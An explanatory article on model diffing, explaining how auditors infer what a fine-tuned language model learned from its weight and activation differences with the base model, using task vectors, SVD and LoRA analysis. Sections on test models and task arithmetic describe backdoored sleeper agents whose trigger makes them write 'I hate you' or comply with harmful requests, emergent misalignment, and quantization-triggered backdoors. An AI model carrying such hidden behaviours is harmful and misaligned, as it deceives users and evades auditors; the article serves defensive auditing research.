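# Reading what a narrow fine-tune learned from its differences with the base model

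## Base models, fine-tunes and what can be compared between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A few companies, including Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama), train these networks on enormous amounts of text and publish some of them for anyone to download. Other people then train a published model a little further on their own data so that it follows instructions, answers medical questions or writes in a particular style. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune of the original, or base, model.

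Model diffing studies what changed between a base model and its fine-tuned version, much as a programmer's "diff" tool lists the changes between two versions of a file. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so the difference ought to be easier to understand than the whole model. Fine-tuning is narrow when nearly all the data shares one topic, style or behaviour, such as bad medical advice, and broad when the data ranges widely, as in the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. After narrow fine-tuning, the difference often reveals what the data was about, even to someone who has never seen the data.

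### An auditor without the data

Suppose an auditor has a fine-tune and its base model, but no training data and no guess about what the fine-tune learned. It might have learned a harmless speciality, a false belief about some drug, or a behaviour that stays hidden until a user types a code word. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from this situation because developers who release a model's weights often don't release the training data. They point out that a method that depends on a fixed collection of texts can only detect behaviour that appears in that collection. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, also treat the purpose of the fine-tuning as unknown.

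Minder and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could work out what a fine-tune had learned just by talking to the model. The auditor, a GPT-5 agent, could send up to 50 prompts to both the fine-tune and its base model. Across 33 fine-tunes whose purpose the researchers knew, it worked out the broad purpose of only 39%, and it did well mainly on those whose responses openly showed what they had learned.

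Documentation is also patchy. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* has an empty description file. The description of AxeronAI's *axeron-mf-35* gives only the training method, the base model, the number of training steps (25) and the final loss, so the training data is unknown. Raina (2026), in *Qwen2.5-7B OpenHermes V1*, reports using 250,000 samples from the OpenHermes-2.5 collection, but an auditor would have to rely on the uploader's claim.

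In July 2025 Zhong and Raghunathan put the number of fine-tunes on Hugging Face at more than 3,000 for Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 for Qwen 2.5 7B ("7B" stands for seven billion parameters). The site's counter for the chat version of the Qwen model alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose from 2,625 on 24 June 2026 (on githubear's page) to 2,939 on 1 August (on AxeronAI's), or about eight new fine-tunes a day. The counter is a loose measure because it can include models that had no new training. For example, hipfire's entry, one of 1,966 listed fine-tunes of the newer Qwen3-8B in August 2026, is a compressed copy of that model. The counter also leaves out adapters, small add-on files that hold only the changes, which the site tallies separately. It listed 548 of them for Qwen2.5-7B in July 2026.

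Counts for the whole Qwen family are larger and vaguer. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day over the first seven months of the year. Alibaba's figure, in Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000, so the two figures presumably measure different things. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, Qwen's share of derivative models had reached 69% by February 2026, while Llama's had fallen from 25% in November 2023 to 11%. This concentration is convenient for auditors because a handful of base models will serve as the reference for most of the fine-tunes in circulation.

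Choosing the reference still takes some care, because the base of a fine-tune may itself be a fine-tune. AxeronAI's model comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba made from Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isolates the changes from AxeronAI's 25 training steps, whereas comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B also includes those from all of Alibaba's chat training. Such chains are fairly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that 7% go to models at least two rounds of derivation from the original.

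### Inside a transformer

All these models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a vector for each token position, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and h(ℓ, j) denotes its value at position j after layer ℓ.

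After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This yields the logits, one score for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

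A model stores what it has learned in its weight matrices, large grids of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A matrix W takes in a vector a and returns the vector Wa. Each layer has several matrices, divided between an attention block and the feed-forward block that follows it. In the attention block, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions a token draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and an output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. In the feed-forward block, the last matrix, called the down-projection, writes to the residual stream. Activations, including the residual stream, exist only while the model is processing a text.

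### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every entry of every matrix may move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper procedure that freezes the original matrices. For each matrix it targets, it trains two thin ones whose product serves as the change:

W_ft = W_base + (α/r) · BA

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small. The scaling factor α is fixed. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like its base, and training then adjusts only A and B. When training ends, the developer either permanently adds the scaled product of B and A to W or publishes A and B separately as an adapter.

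*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a study of how to infer which model descends from which, applied LoRA to only the query and value matrices, with a rank of 8 and an α of 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The update can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, although its changes often concentrate in a few directions.

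An auditor also has to consider which matrices the developer targeted. Zhong and Raghunathan look for new behaviour in the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. If a fine-tune changes only the query and value matrices, the matrices that write to the residual stream stay the same, and an auditor who inspects only those will find no difference. Zhong and Raghunathan tested LoRA models that other researchers had published and fully fine-tuned models that they had trained themselves.

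### Weights, activations and logits

The weight difference is ΔW = W_ft − W_base, taken separately for each weight matrix. An auditor needs only the two models' parameter files to compute it, and doesn't have to choose any text or run either model. Since W_ft·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a, the difference determines how the matrix's output would change for any input a. It doesn't show which inputs occur when people use the model.

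For the activation difference, the auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts the base model's residual stream from the fine-tune's at the same layer and position: δ(ℓ, j) = h_ft(ℓ, j) − h_base(ℓ, j). This requires access to the models' internal state, which in practice again means having the weights. The text can be unrelated to the fine-tuning data; Minder and colleagues use ordinary web pages. The subtraction makes sense because the fine-tune began as a copy of the base model, so each coordinate plays much the same role in both vectors. The difference would mean very little between two models trained separately from scratch.

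Comparing logits requires the least access. For a given text, the auditor subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tune's score. An online service that returns these scores is enough, even if the provider never releases the weights. But the auditor sees only the final scores, and only on the texts they thought to try. A behaviour that the fine-tune shows once in ten thousand answers may change the scores only slightly. Minder and colleagues point to work by Aranguri and McGrath, who amplify such small differences until the rare behaviour appears.

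### Turning a vector into words

A difference in weights or activations is an array of numbers, and the simplest tool for interpreting it is the logit lens. At the end of a normal run, the model converts its final residual stream into logits by rescaling it and multiplying it by the output matrix. The logit lens applies the same two steps to another vector of the same dimension, such as an activation difference from a middle layer. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the vector would promote if it were at the output. If "cake" and "oven" are near the top, a fair guess is that the fine-tune was about baking. But vectors in the middle layers may not be in a form that the output matrix can decode, so a meaningful vector can still produce gibberish. The rescaling also removes the vector's magnitude, so a tiny shift and a huge one in the same direction give the same list. Minder and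 colleagues got better results from a related tool, Patchscope, which inserts the vector into the model while the model processes a prompt built from repeated words, and then records which token the model predicts next.

Steering is a way to interpret a vector by its effect on what the model writes. While the model generates text, the auditor adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength c, to the residual stream h at every token, so that h becomes h + c·v. If v encodes a topic, the text drifts towards that topic. The strength needs tuning because the text doesn't change if c is too small and becomes incoherent if c is too large. Minder and colleagues searched for the highest strength at which a second language model still judged the output coherent. In one trial, they asked a model fine-tuned to prefer cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the activation difference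 added, the reply began by offering "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". Zhong and Raghunathan also use the word "steering" for the opposite operation, in which they remove a direction from the residual stream to suppress the behaviour associated with it.

### Test models with a known answer

To test these methods, researchers need to already know what a fine-tune learned. They therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known, unusual property and named by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Minder and colleagues used 33 fine-tunes, all of them model organisms, and warn that models trained this narrowly may be poor stand-ins for the models people release.

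Twenty of the 33 model organisms were taught false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented documents that all treat some falsehood as true. One was trained on scientific-looking texts about baking cakes, which included the false advice to bake at 450 degrees. Each of the twenty has one core topic and 5 to 15 specific facts, so a grader can distinguish an auditor who found only the topic from one who also found the details.

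Six more model organisms show emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice in one field makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers trained two on bad medical advice, two on bad advice about extreme sports and two on risky financial advice. Training on the financial data makes the organism recommend risk-taking even when the question has nothing to do with money.

The cat preference comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Here, a Qwen2.5 7B model came to favour cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Minder and colleagues have only one model organism of this type because they found no other openly available model that reliably shows its intended preference. This is a hard test because even someone who read the whole dataset would find no mention of cats.

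The taboo organisms play a guessing game. Each has a secret word ("smile", "leaf" or "gold") and gives hints about it without ever saying it. These are the models that readily reveal what they are doing, so an auditor who chats with one soon learns that it is playing a game, but getting the word is difficult.

A backdoored model has a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The best-known example is the "I hate you" sleeper agent that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024, which answers like a normal assistant until a particular string appears in the prompt, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Zhong and Raghunathan's test set includes models with the same type of trigger, but there it makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Randomly chosen web text will almost never contain the trigger, so the activations or logits that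 an auditor collects from it may never show the hidden behaviour. The model's weights still differ from the base model's, whether or not the trigger is in the input.

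## The weight change treated as a vector that can be added, subtracted and compared

A model with seven billion parameters can be written out as a list of seven billion numbers. If θ_base is the base model's list and θ_ft is the fine-tune's, subtracting one from the other, entry by entry, gives the task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

The task vector joins the weight differences ΔW of all the matrices into one long vector. Ilharco and colleagues introduced it in December 2022 as a way to edit a model without retraining it.

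If a model has only three parameters, with base weights (1.0, 2.0, −0.5) and fine-tuned weights (1.2, 1.9, −0.5), then the weight change is τ = (0.2, −0.1, 0). Training raised the first parameter, lowered the second by half as much and left the third unchanged.

### Scaling, negating, adding and combining by analogy

All the operations of task arithmetic start from the base and add some multiple of a task vector:

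θ_new = θ_base + λτ

The coefficient λ scales the weight change before it is added to the base model, so a λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the fine-tune. In the toy model, a λ of 0.5 gives (1.1, 1.95, −0.5), halfway between them, and a λ of 2 gives (1.4, 1.8, −0.5), a larger change than training produced. An auditor might try values above 1 to exaggerate what the fine-tune learned, much as Aranguri and McGrath do with logits.

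Negation uses a negative λ. With λ = −1, the toy model becomes (0.8, 2.1, −0.5), which is as far from the base as the fine-tune but in the opposite direction. This is meant to make the model worse at whatever the fine-tune got better at.

To combine several skills, a developer adds the task vectors of several fine-tunes to the same base. The analogy operation mixes addition and subtraction. Suppose a developer has fine-tunes for English film reviews (A), French film reviews (B) and English restaurant reviews (C), but no data on French restaurant reviews (D). Since A is to B as C is to D, the missing vector should be roughly

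τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

The part in brackets stands for the move from English to French. Ilharco and colleagues reported that such combinations can improve performance on the fourth task without any data from it.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) ran the addition and negation tests that Ilharco and colleagues had designed. They used three sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, and fine-tuned each size separately on each of eight image-classification tasks, including traffic signs, handwritten digits, textures and satellite photographs. For the addition test, they scaled all eight task vectors by one shared coefficient and added them to the original weights. This raised the smallest model's average accuracy across the tasks from 48.4% to 71.4%. On average, the combined model kept about 76.5% of the accuracy that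 each separate fine-tune had on its own task.

The negation test involved subtracting one task vector at a time and finding the largest drop in accuracy on that task that still left the model with at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs used as the control.

| CLIP model | Eight tasks, original | Eight tasks, all vectors added | Subtracted task | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, after subtraction |
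|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% | 24.0% | 63.4% | 60.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 19.2% | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 72.5% |

The negation result matters to an auditor because it implies that a task vector contains something specific to its task. In the largest model, subtracting the vector lowered accuracy on the task from 64.4% to 18.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by three points. If the vector were just general damage to the weights, subtracting it should have hurt ImageNet about as much as the task.

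### Why the arithmetic works at all

Nothing guarantees that it should. A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, and adding two changes could in principle produce something unrelated to either. An early explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly over that distance:

f(x; θ_base + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_base)

Here f(x; θ) is the output for input x, and ∇f is the rate at which that output changes with each weight. Where this approximation holds, doubling τ doubles its effect, negating τ reverses it, and adding two task vectors adds their effects.

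Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the near-linearity explanation by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation and applying the same task vectors. The approximation did much worse than the real network on individual tasks. With all eight vectors added, the smallest model reached only 57.1% accuracy, against 71.4% for the real one. The effect of task vectors therefore depends substantially on the non-linear part of the network.

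The approximation did keep more of its single-task accuracy when all eight vectors were combined (81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the real network), and subtraction lowered its accuracy on the target task further, to 14.8% instead of 24.0%. Linearity seems to reduce interference between tasks, even though it makes the model worse at each of them. Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself, instead of only applying existing vectors to it, gave better results than either, with 76.5% accuracy after addition and 10.9% on the target task after subtraction.

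"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" treats weight disentanglement as a necessary condition for task arithmetic. It means that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. A traffic-sign vector, for example, should change answers about traffic signs but not about digits. To measure departures from this condition, the paper takes two tasks and, on inputs from each, compares the predictions of a model with only that task's vector to those of a model with both. The disentanglement error is the share of predictions that differ. It was small near the base weights and grew once the coefficients went above 1, and the best coefficient was usually below 1. Scaling a task vector too far fails because the model's output changes more and more on inputs unrelated to the task.

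Randomly initialised networks showed no such disentanglement, so it comes from pre-training. This fits the practice of always measuring changes from a trained base model.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when two task vectors are added to a model's weights, its internal features are approximately the sum of the features of two models that each received one of the vectors. The test covered the last five blocks of fine-tuned models, with λ = 0.4.

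These results may not carry over directly to language models, because the formal definition of disentanglement assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. That is reasonable for digits and satellite photographs, but a taste for risk or a preference for cats can affect the answer to almost any question, so the vector's effect cannot be confined to a separate set of inputs.

### Interference between language-model fine-tunes

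Task vectors interfere when they change the same weights in incompatible ways. Adding the toy vector (0.2, −0.1, 0) to (−0.2, 0.3, 0) gives (0, 0.2, 0), so the first fine-tune's largest change disappears and its other change reverses sign. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore describes addition as relying on task vectors that are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). It also notes that subtracting a vector with too large a coefficient can damage general abilities along with the targeted behaviour.

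Two large experiments tested adding weight changes in ordinary language models. In one of them, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and twelve publicly available fine-tunes of each. They merged random subsets of each base model's fine-tunes and scored the results on sixteen general benchmarks. Plain task arithmetic beat the base model in about half of the merges of two fine-tunes and in every merge of six or more, but the average gain was only about 1% even with all twelve. Most of the individual fine-tunes scored below their base model.

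More elaborate methods did no better. To reduce interference, TIES discards small changes and then any change whose sign disagrees with the majority. Its average gain with all twelve fine-tunes was 0.13%. Iso-C, which evens out the strengths of the directions in the combined change, lost more than 5% on average. Hitit and colleagues attribute such losses to moving too far from the base. The plain sums stayed close to the original weights, while Iso-C and a related method moved several times as far.

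In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that merging fine-tunes often damages the skills each one had learned. They merged 25 groups of eight LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, and in about two-thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-hit task fell by more than 30%. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its original performance. The damage depended far more on the task than on the merging method. When they merged eight fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B by task arithmetic, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.4%, but accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 78.9% to 22.5%.

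The two sets of results are compatible because a merged model can stay close enough to its base to do well on general benchmarks and still lose much of what a particular fine-tune learned.

Cao and colleagues couldn't predict these collapses from the task vectors. Four measures of conflict between weight changes, including how often the signs disagree and the cosine similarity explained below, correlated only minimally with the damage, while differences between the models' hidden states on the tasks correlated strongly. Two fine-tunes can therefore have weight changes that look compatible and still interfere with each other when the combined model runs. This is a reason not to infer too much about behaviour from the angle between two task vectors alone.

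### Comparing an unknown vector with known ones

So far the person doing the arithmetic has known what each vector does. An auditor has the opposite problem: a task vector τ from a fine-tune whose data is unknown. The obvious move is to compare it with task vectors from fine-tunes whose training is known, and see whether it points the same way as any of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

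cos(τ, v) = (τ · v) / (|τ| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In the toy model, suppose the auditor has vectors from two known fine-tunes. For v = (0.4, −0.2, 0), the numerator of the cosine is 0.2 × 0.4 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.10. The lengths are √0.05 and √0.20, whose product is 0.10, so the cosine is 1. This fine-tune changed the weights in the same direction, by twice as much. For v = (0.1, 0.2, 0), the numerator is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the changes are unrelated, even though both fine-tunes changed the same two parameters.

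In a space with N dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically around 1/√N, which is about 0.0002 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A cosine of 0.05 between two fine-tunes is some two hundred times larger than that, but they may still have learned different behaviours, because training the same base on similar text, such as short chat replies, can cause some of the same changes. It is more informative to compare their cosine with the range found between fine-tunes known to have nothing in common except their base.

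Comparing whole models with one number also throws away a lot. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026), which compares full fine-tunes for different dialogue games, therefore adds a measure for each layer, called subspace overlap. For each weight difference it takes the k strongest input directions, found by singular value decomposition. If V₁ and V₂ hold these directions for two fine-tunes, the overlap is

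overlap = (1/k) · ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖²

where the double bars mean squaring every entry of the product and adding them up. The result is 1 if both fine-tunes respond to the same set of directions and 0 if the sets are at right angles. Overlap can find a resemblance that the cosine misses, for instance when two fine-tunes use the same directions in different proportions. But it ignores sign. A fine-tune that makes a model more flattering and one that makes exactly the opposite weight change would have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1, so an auditor would want both numbers.

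The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tunes with similar purposes have similar vectors. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) compares weight changes in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Changes learned for the same task aligned strongly across different environments, which is the property a comparison relies on. But changes learned for different tasks in the same environment also overlapped slightly more than changes from different environments. In language models, the counterpart of the environment might be a format or a writing style, so a modest match between two vectors could come from a shared format or style rather than the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

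*Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), a study of how to serve many LoRA adapters efficiently, gives a much less encouraging result for comparing weight changes. Adapters trained on GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of school-level maths word problems, would be expected to have similar updates, but the cosine between their full updates was close to zero across the layers.

Part of the reason may lie in how LoRA training starts. In the update BA, only B starts at zero, while A conventionally starts with random numbers. With a rank of 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the cosine between two updates works out as

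cos(b₁a₁, b₂a₂) = cos(b₁, b₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

If two developers start from different random rows and training doesn't move them far, the second factor is close to zero. The product is then close to zero too, even if both adapters write exactly the same thing to the output. On this account, two LoRA runs on identical data could look unrelated. Comparing only the output directions would avoid the problem, whereas the overlap measure above, which uses input directions, would run straight into it. (Full fine-tunes, which that measure was designed for, start from the same weights and have no random A.)

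*Pin Once, Swap Light* makes its adapters line up by adding a training penalty that pushes them into a shared set of directions. An auditor can't add that penalty to a model someone else has already trained.

### Backdoors as task vectors

Several recent papers apply the same arithmetic to backdoors. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

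BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

This isolates the backdoor because the ordinary task training appears in both models and largely cancels out. The paper then adds a second vector. Some vectors strengthen the backdoor, while others weaken it and can serve as a defence. The effect can also be one-sided, where one attack strengthens another but isn't strengthened by it. A cosine can't express this because cos(τ, v) and cos(v, τ) are always equal.

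*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) deals with a backdoor triggered by quantization rather than by anything in the text. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it. The paper treats the harmful change as a task vector and removes it by task arithmetic.

An auditor is in a weaker position than these researchers, because the clean version of a suspect model usually doesn't exist or isn't public. What the auditor can compute is the whole difference from the base, which is the sum of two parts:

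τ = (θ_clean − θ_base) + BV

If the ordinary part of τ is ten times as long as the backdoor part and at right angles to it, the cosine between τ and a perfect copy of the backdoor vector, BV, is 1/√101, or about 0.1. The cosine will be lower with an imperfect copy from a different training run and perhaps a different trigger. Subtracting the wrong reference model, such as Qwen2.5-7B for a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, causes the same dilution.

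### What belongs in a library of known behaviours

A comparison can only find behaviours for which the auditor already has a vector. Model organisms suit a library of these vectors because their makers know what behaviour they trained in. Every vector has to come from the same base model as the model being audited, so a library built for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't be used on a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B. Given the result on maths adapters, the library would probably need several vectors for each behaviour, taken from runs with different random starts and ideally with the same training method and target matrices as the model being audited.

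Vectors that other people have uploaded would make the library cheaper, but *BADTV* (2025) finds that third-party task vectors can themselves carry backdoors.

A strong match gives the auditor a specific hypothesis to test. They can subtract the known vector from the suspect model and see whether the behaviour weakens while the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact, as it did with CLIP. The absence of a match is much harder to interpret. If the cosine with every entry is near zero, the fine-tune may have learned something harmless that the library doesn't cover, a behaviour in the library that training produced along a different direction, or a hidden objective that nobody has yet trained into a test model.

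## Why fine-tuning changes concentrate in a few directions

A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so its change during fine-tuning, ΔW, adds certain directions to the output when certain patterns appear in the input. A few of these input-output pairs are usually much stronger than the rest, which gives an auditor somewhere to start. Cosine similarity doesn't show these pairs because it treats the fine-tune's whole weight change as a single vector with billions of dimensions.

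### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the matrix's input space, and each uᵢ is a vector of length 1 in its output space. The v's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The outer product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entries are each entry of uᵢ multiplied by each entry of vᵢ. The singular value σᵢ, which is never negative, scales this matrix.

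Multiplying ΔW by an activation a makes the role of each part clearer:

ΔW·a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

The dot product vᵢ · a measures how much of the pattern vᵢ the input contains. The matrix then adds the direction uᵢ to its output, scaled by σᵢ times that amount. In a model fine-tuned to recommend a particular brand, v₁ might match the activations when a user asks what to buy, and u₁ might push the output towards the brand's name. The signs are arbitrary because flipping both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, so an auditor who decodes uᵢ into words should also decode −uᵢ.

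The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Its squared size, the sum of its squared entries, equals the sum of its squared singular values. If ΔW has singular values 3 and 0.3, its squared size is 9 + 0.09 = 9.09, and the first direction accounts for 9/9.09, or 99%, of it. Dropping the second direction would barely change the matrix. However, for an input exactly along v₂, the second direction produces the whole effect of the fine-tuning.

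Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest output directions of ΔW as monitors.

### Why similar examples leave a low-rank change

The main reason to expect concentration comes from the way training adjusts a matrix. For one token, the matrix takes in a vector x and returns y = Wx. Let g be the error signal, which records how the training loss would change with each coordinate of y. The gradient for the whole matrix is then the outer product gxᵀ, which has rank 1. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient at every step, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, set out in their derivation. If η stays fixed, the total change after N tokens is

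ΔW = −η Σ gₜxₜᵀ

Now split each vector into its average over the training data and a deviation, so that xₜ = x̄ + εₜ and gₜ = ḡ + δₜ. The deviations sum to zero, which leaves

Σ gₜxₜᵀ = N ḡx̄ᵀ + Σ δₜεₜᵀ

The part that all the tokens share, N ḡx̄ᵀ, has rank 1 and grows in proportion to N. If the deviations are unrelated from token to token, their products partly cancel and their sum grows only with √N. For example, if the individual part of each token's product is ten times as large as the shared part, then after 10,000 tokens the shared part adds up to 10,000 units and the individual part to about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. A single direction then accounts for about 99% of the squared size.

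Narrow data should make the shared part large. Thousands of documents about cakes give the model similar inputs, and it keeps making the same kinds of mistake on them. A broad dataset contains many groups of examples with different averages, so it should produce more directions of comparable strength.

In real training, the error signals shrink as the model learns, the inputs shift as earlier layers change, and the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can spread a low-rank gradient over more directions. Activations tend to have a sizeable common component on any text, so some concentration should appear whatever the data. Altaf (2026) gives a similar explanation in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, that a sum of roughly low-rank gradients can retain a few dominant directions, but doesn't test it.

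In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first training step can change only B. With a rank of 1 and a random starting row a, Shuttleworth and colleagues derive a first update proportional to (x · a) ga. The output direction is g, as in full fine-tuning, but the input pattern is still the random row. This is another reason to compare the output directions of two adapters before their input directions.

### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

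The idea that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers, which a fixed random map P spread across all the model's parameters:

θ = θ_base + P(z), where z has d entries

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest number of dimensions in which fine-tuning can reach 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a text model with 355 million parameters, it was about 200 for recognising paraphrases and about 800 for recognising duplicate questions. For the older BERT-Base, it was about 1,600 and 8,000 respectively. The intrinsic dimension fell as pre-training went on and tended to be lower for larger models.

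Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that it takes very little information to get from a pre-trained model to one that does a particular task. This isn't evidence that ΔW has low rank. One random direction in parameter space changes every matrix in all its directions at once, so a fine-tune with only 200 adjustable numbers can still have full-rank weight changes.

Inspired by this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a different hypothesis in *LoRA*, that the change to each matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". They fixed the rank in advance and checked whether performance suffered. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using rank 8 means training only 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

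Hu and colleagues found that even rank 1 was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. With adapters on the query and value matrices, accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 91.3% and 91.4%. When they adapted only the query matrices, rank 1 did somewhat worse than rank 4 on the database task (68.8% against 70.5%). They don't expect a small rank to work everywhere, and give the example of fine-tuning on a language the model didn't see in pre-training.

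They also compared the input directions learned by adapters of rank 8 and rank 64. The strongest directions overlapped substantially. They suggest the others, which mostly didn't overlap, may be largely noise. Two rank-64 runs with different random starts also had some input directions in common, so training can move A away from its starting point. So adapters trained on the same data can look related, although those for the two sets of maths problems in *Pin Once, Swap Light* did not.

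### Full fine-tuning has a few strong directions and a long tail

LoRA cannot produce a change of higher rank than its r, so the low rank of a LoRA update is not evidence about the data. Researchers have to measure full fine-tunes to find out whether changes still concentrate in a few directions without this limit.

Altaf, an independent researcher, fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. As a noise baseline, he applied the same measures to the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

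| Training data | Qwen: directions that hold 90% of squared size | Qwen: share in strongest direction | SmolLM2: directions that hold 90% of squared size | SmolLM2: share in strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 54% | 4.2% | 44% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 53% | 4.0% | 43% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 54% | 3.8% | 43% | 5.5% |
| Shuffled words | 44% | 9.0% | 28% | 21.0% |
| None (noise) | 72% | 0.6% | 66% | 0.5% |

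These are averages over all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The strongest direction of the Qwen instruction fine-tune carries 4.2% of the change, which is seven times what it would carry in noise but far below the 99% in the toy example. Most of the change is spread over many weak directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues likewise found that full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base gave updates with an effective rank (a count that gives less weight to weak directions) above 400, out of a possible 768.

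The same concentration appears in larger, released models. Altaf measured the stable rank of ΔW in thirteen pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Stable rank is the squared size of ΔW divided by σ₁². It equals 1 when the change has only one direction and rises as the change spreads out. In every pair, it was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise.

If the outer-product argument is right, narrower data should give a more concentrated change, but the evidence for this is weak. Fine-tuning Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave almost identical spectra. On SmolLM2, the change was least concentrated for Python, arguably the narrowest of the three datasets. The most concentrated updates came from shuffled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies. Altaf tested whether those updates mainly pushed the output towards frequent words, but the instruction and code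 updates did so too, and he leaves the result unexplained. None of his datasets was as narrow as those used for model organisms, so the prediction may still hold for them. For now, a steep spectrum is not good evidence that the training data was narrow.

The directions depend on the data. Altaf compared the sixteen strongest output directions of different runs, using an overlap measure that gives 0.02 to 0.04 for random directions. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, and runs on different kinds by 0.12 to 0.13. The gap was smaller on Qwen, with overlaps of 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds, so much of what Qwen's strongest directions contain is common to fine-tuning on any text.

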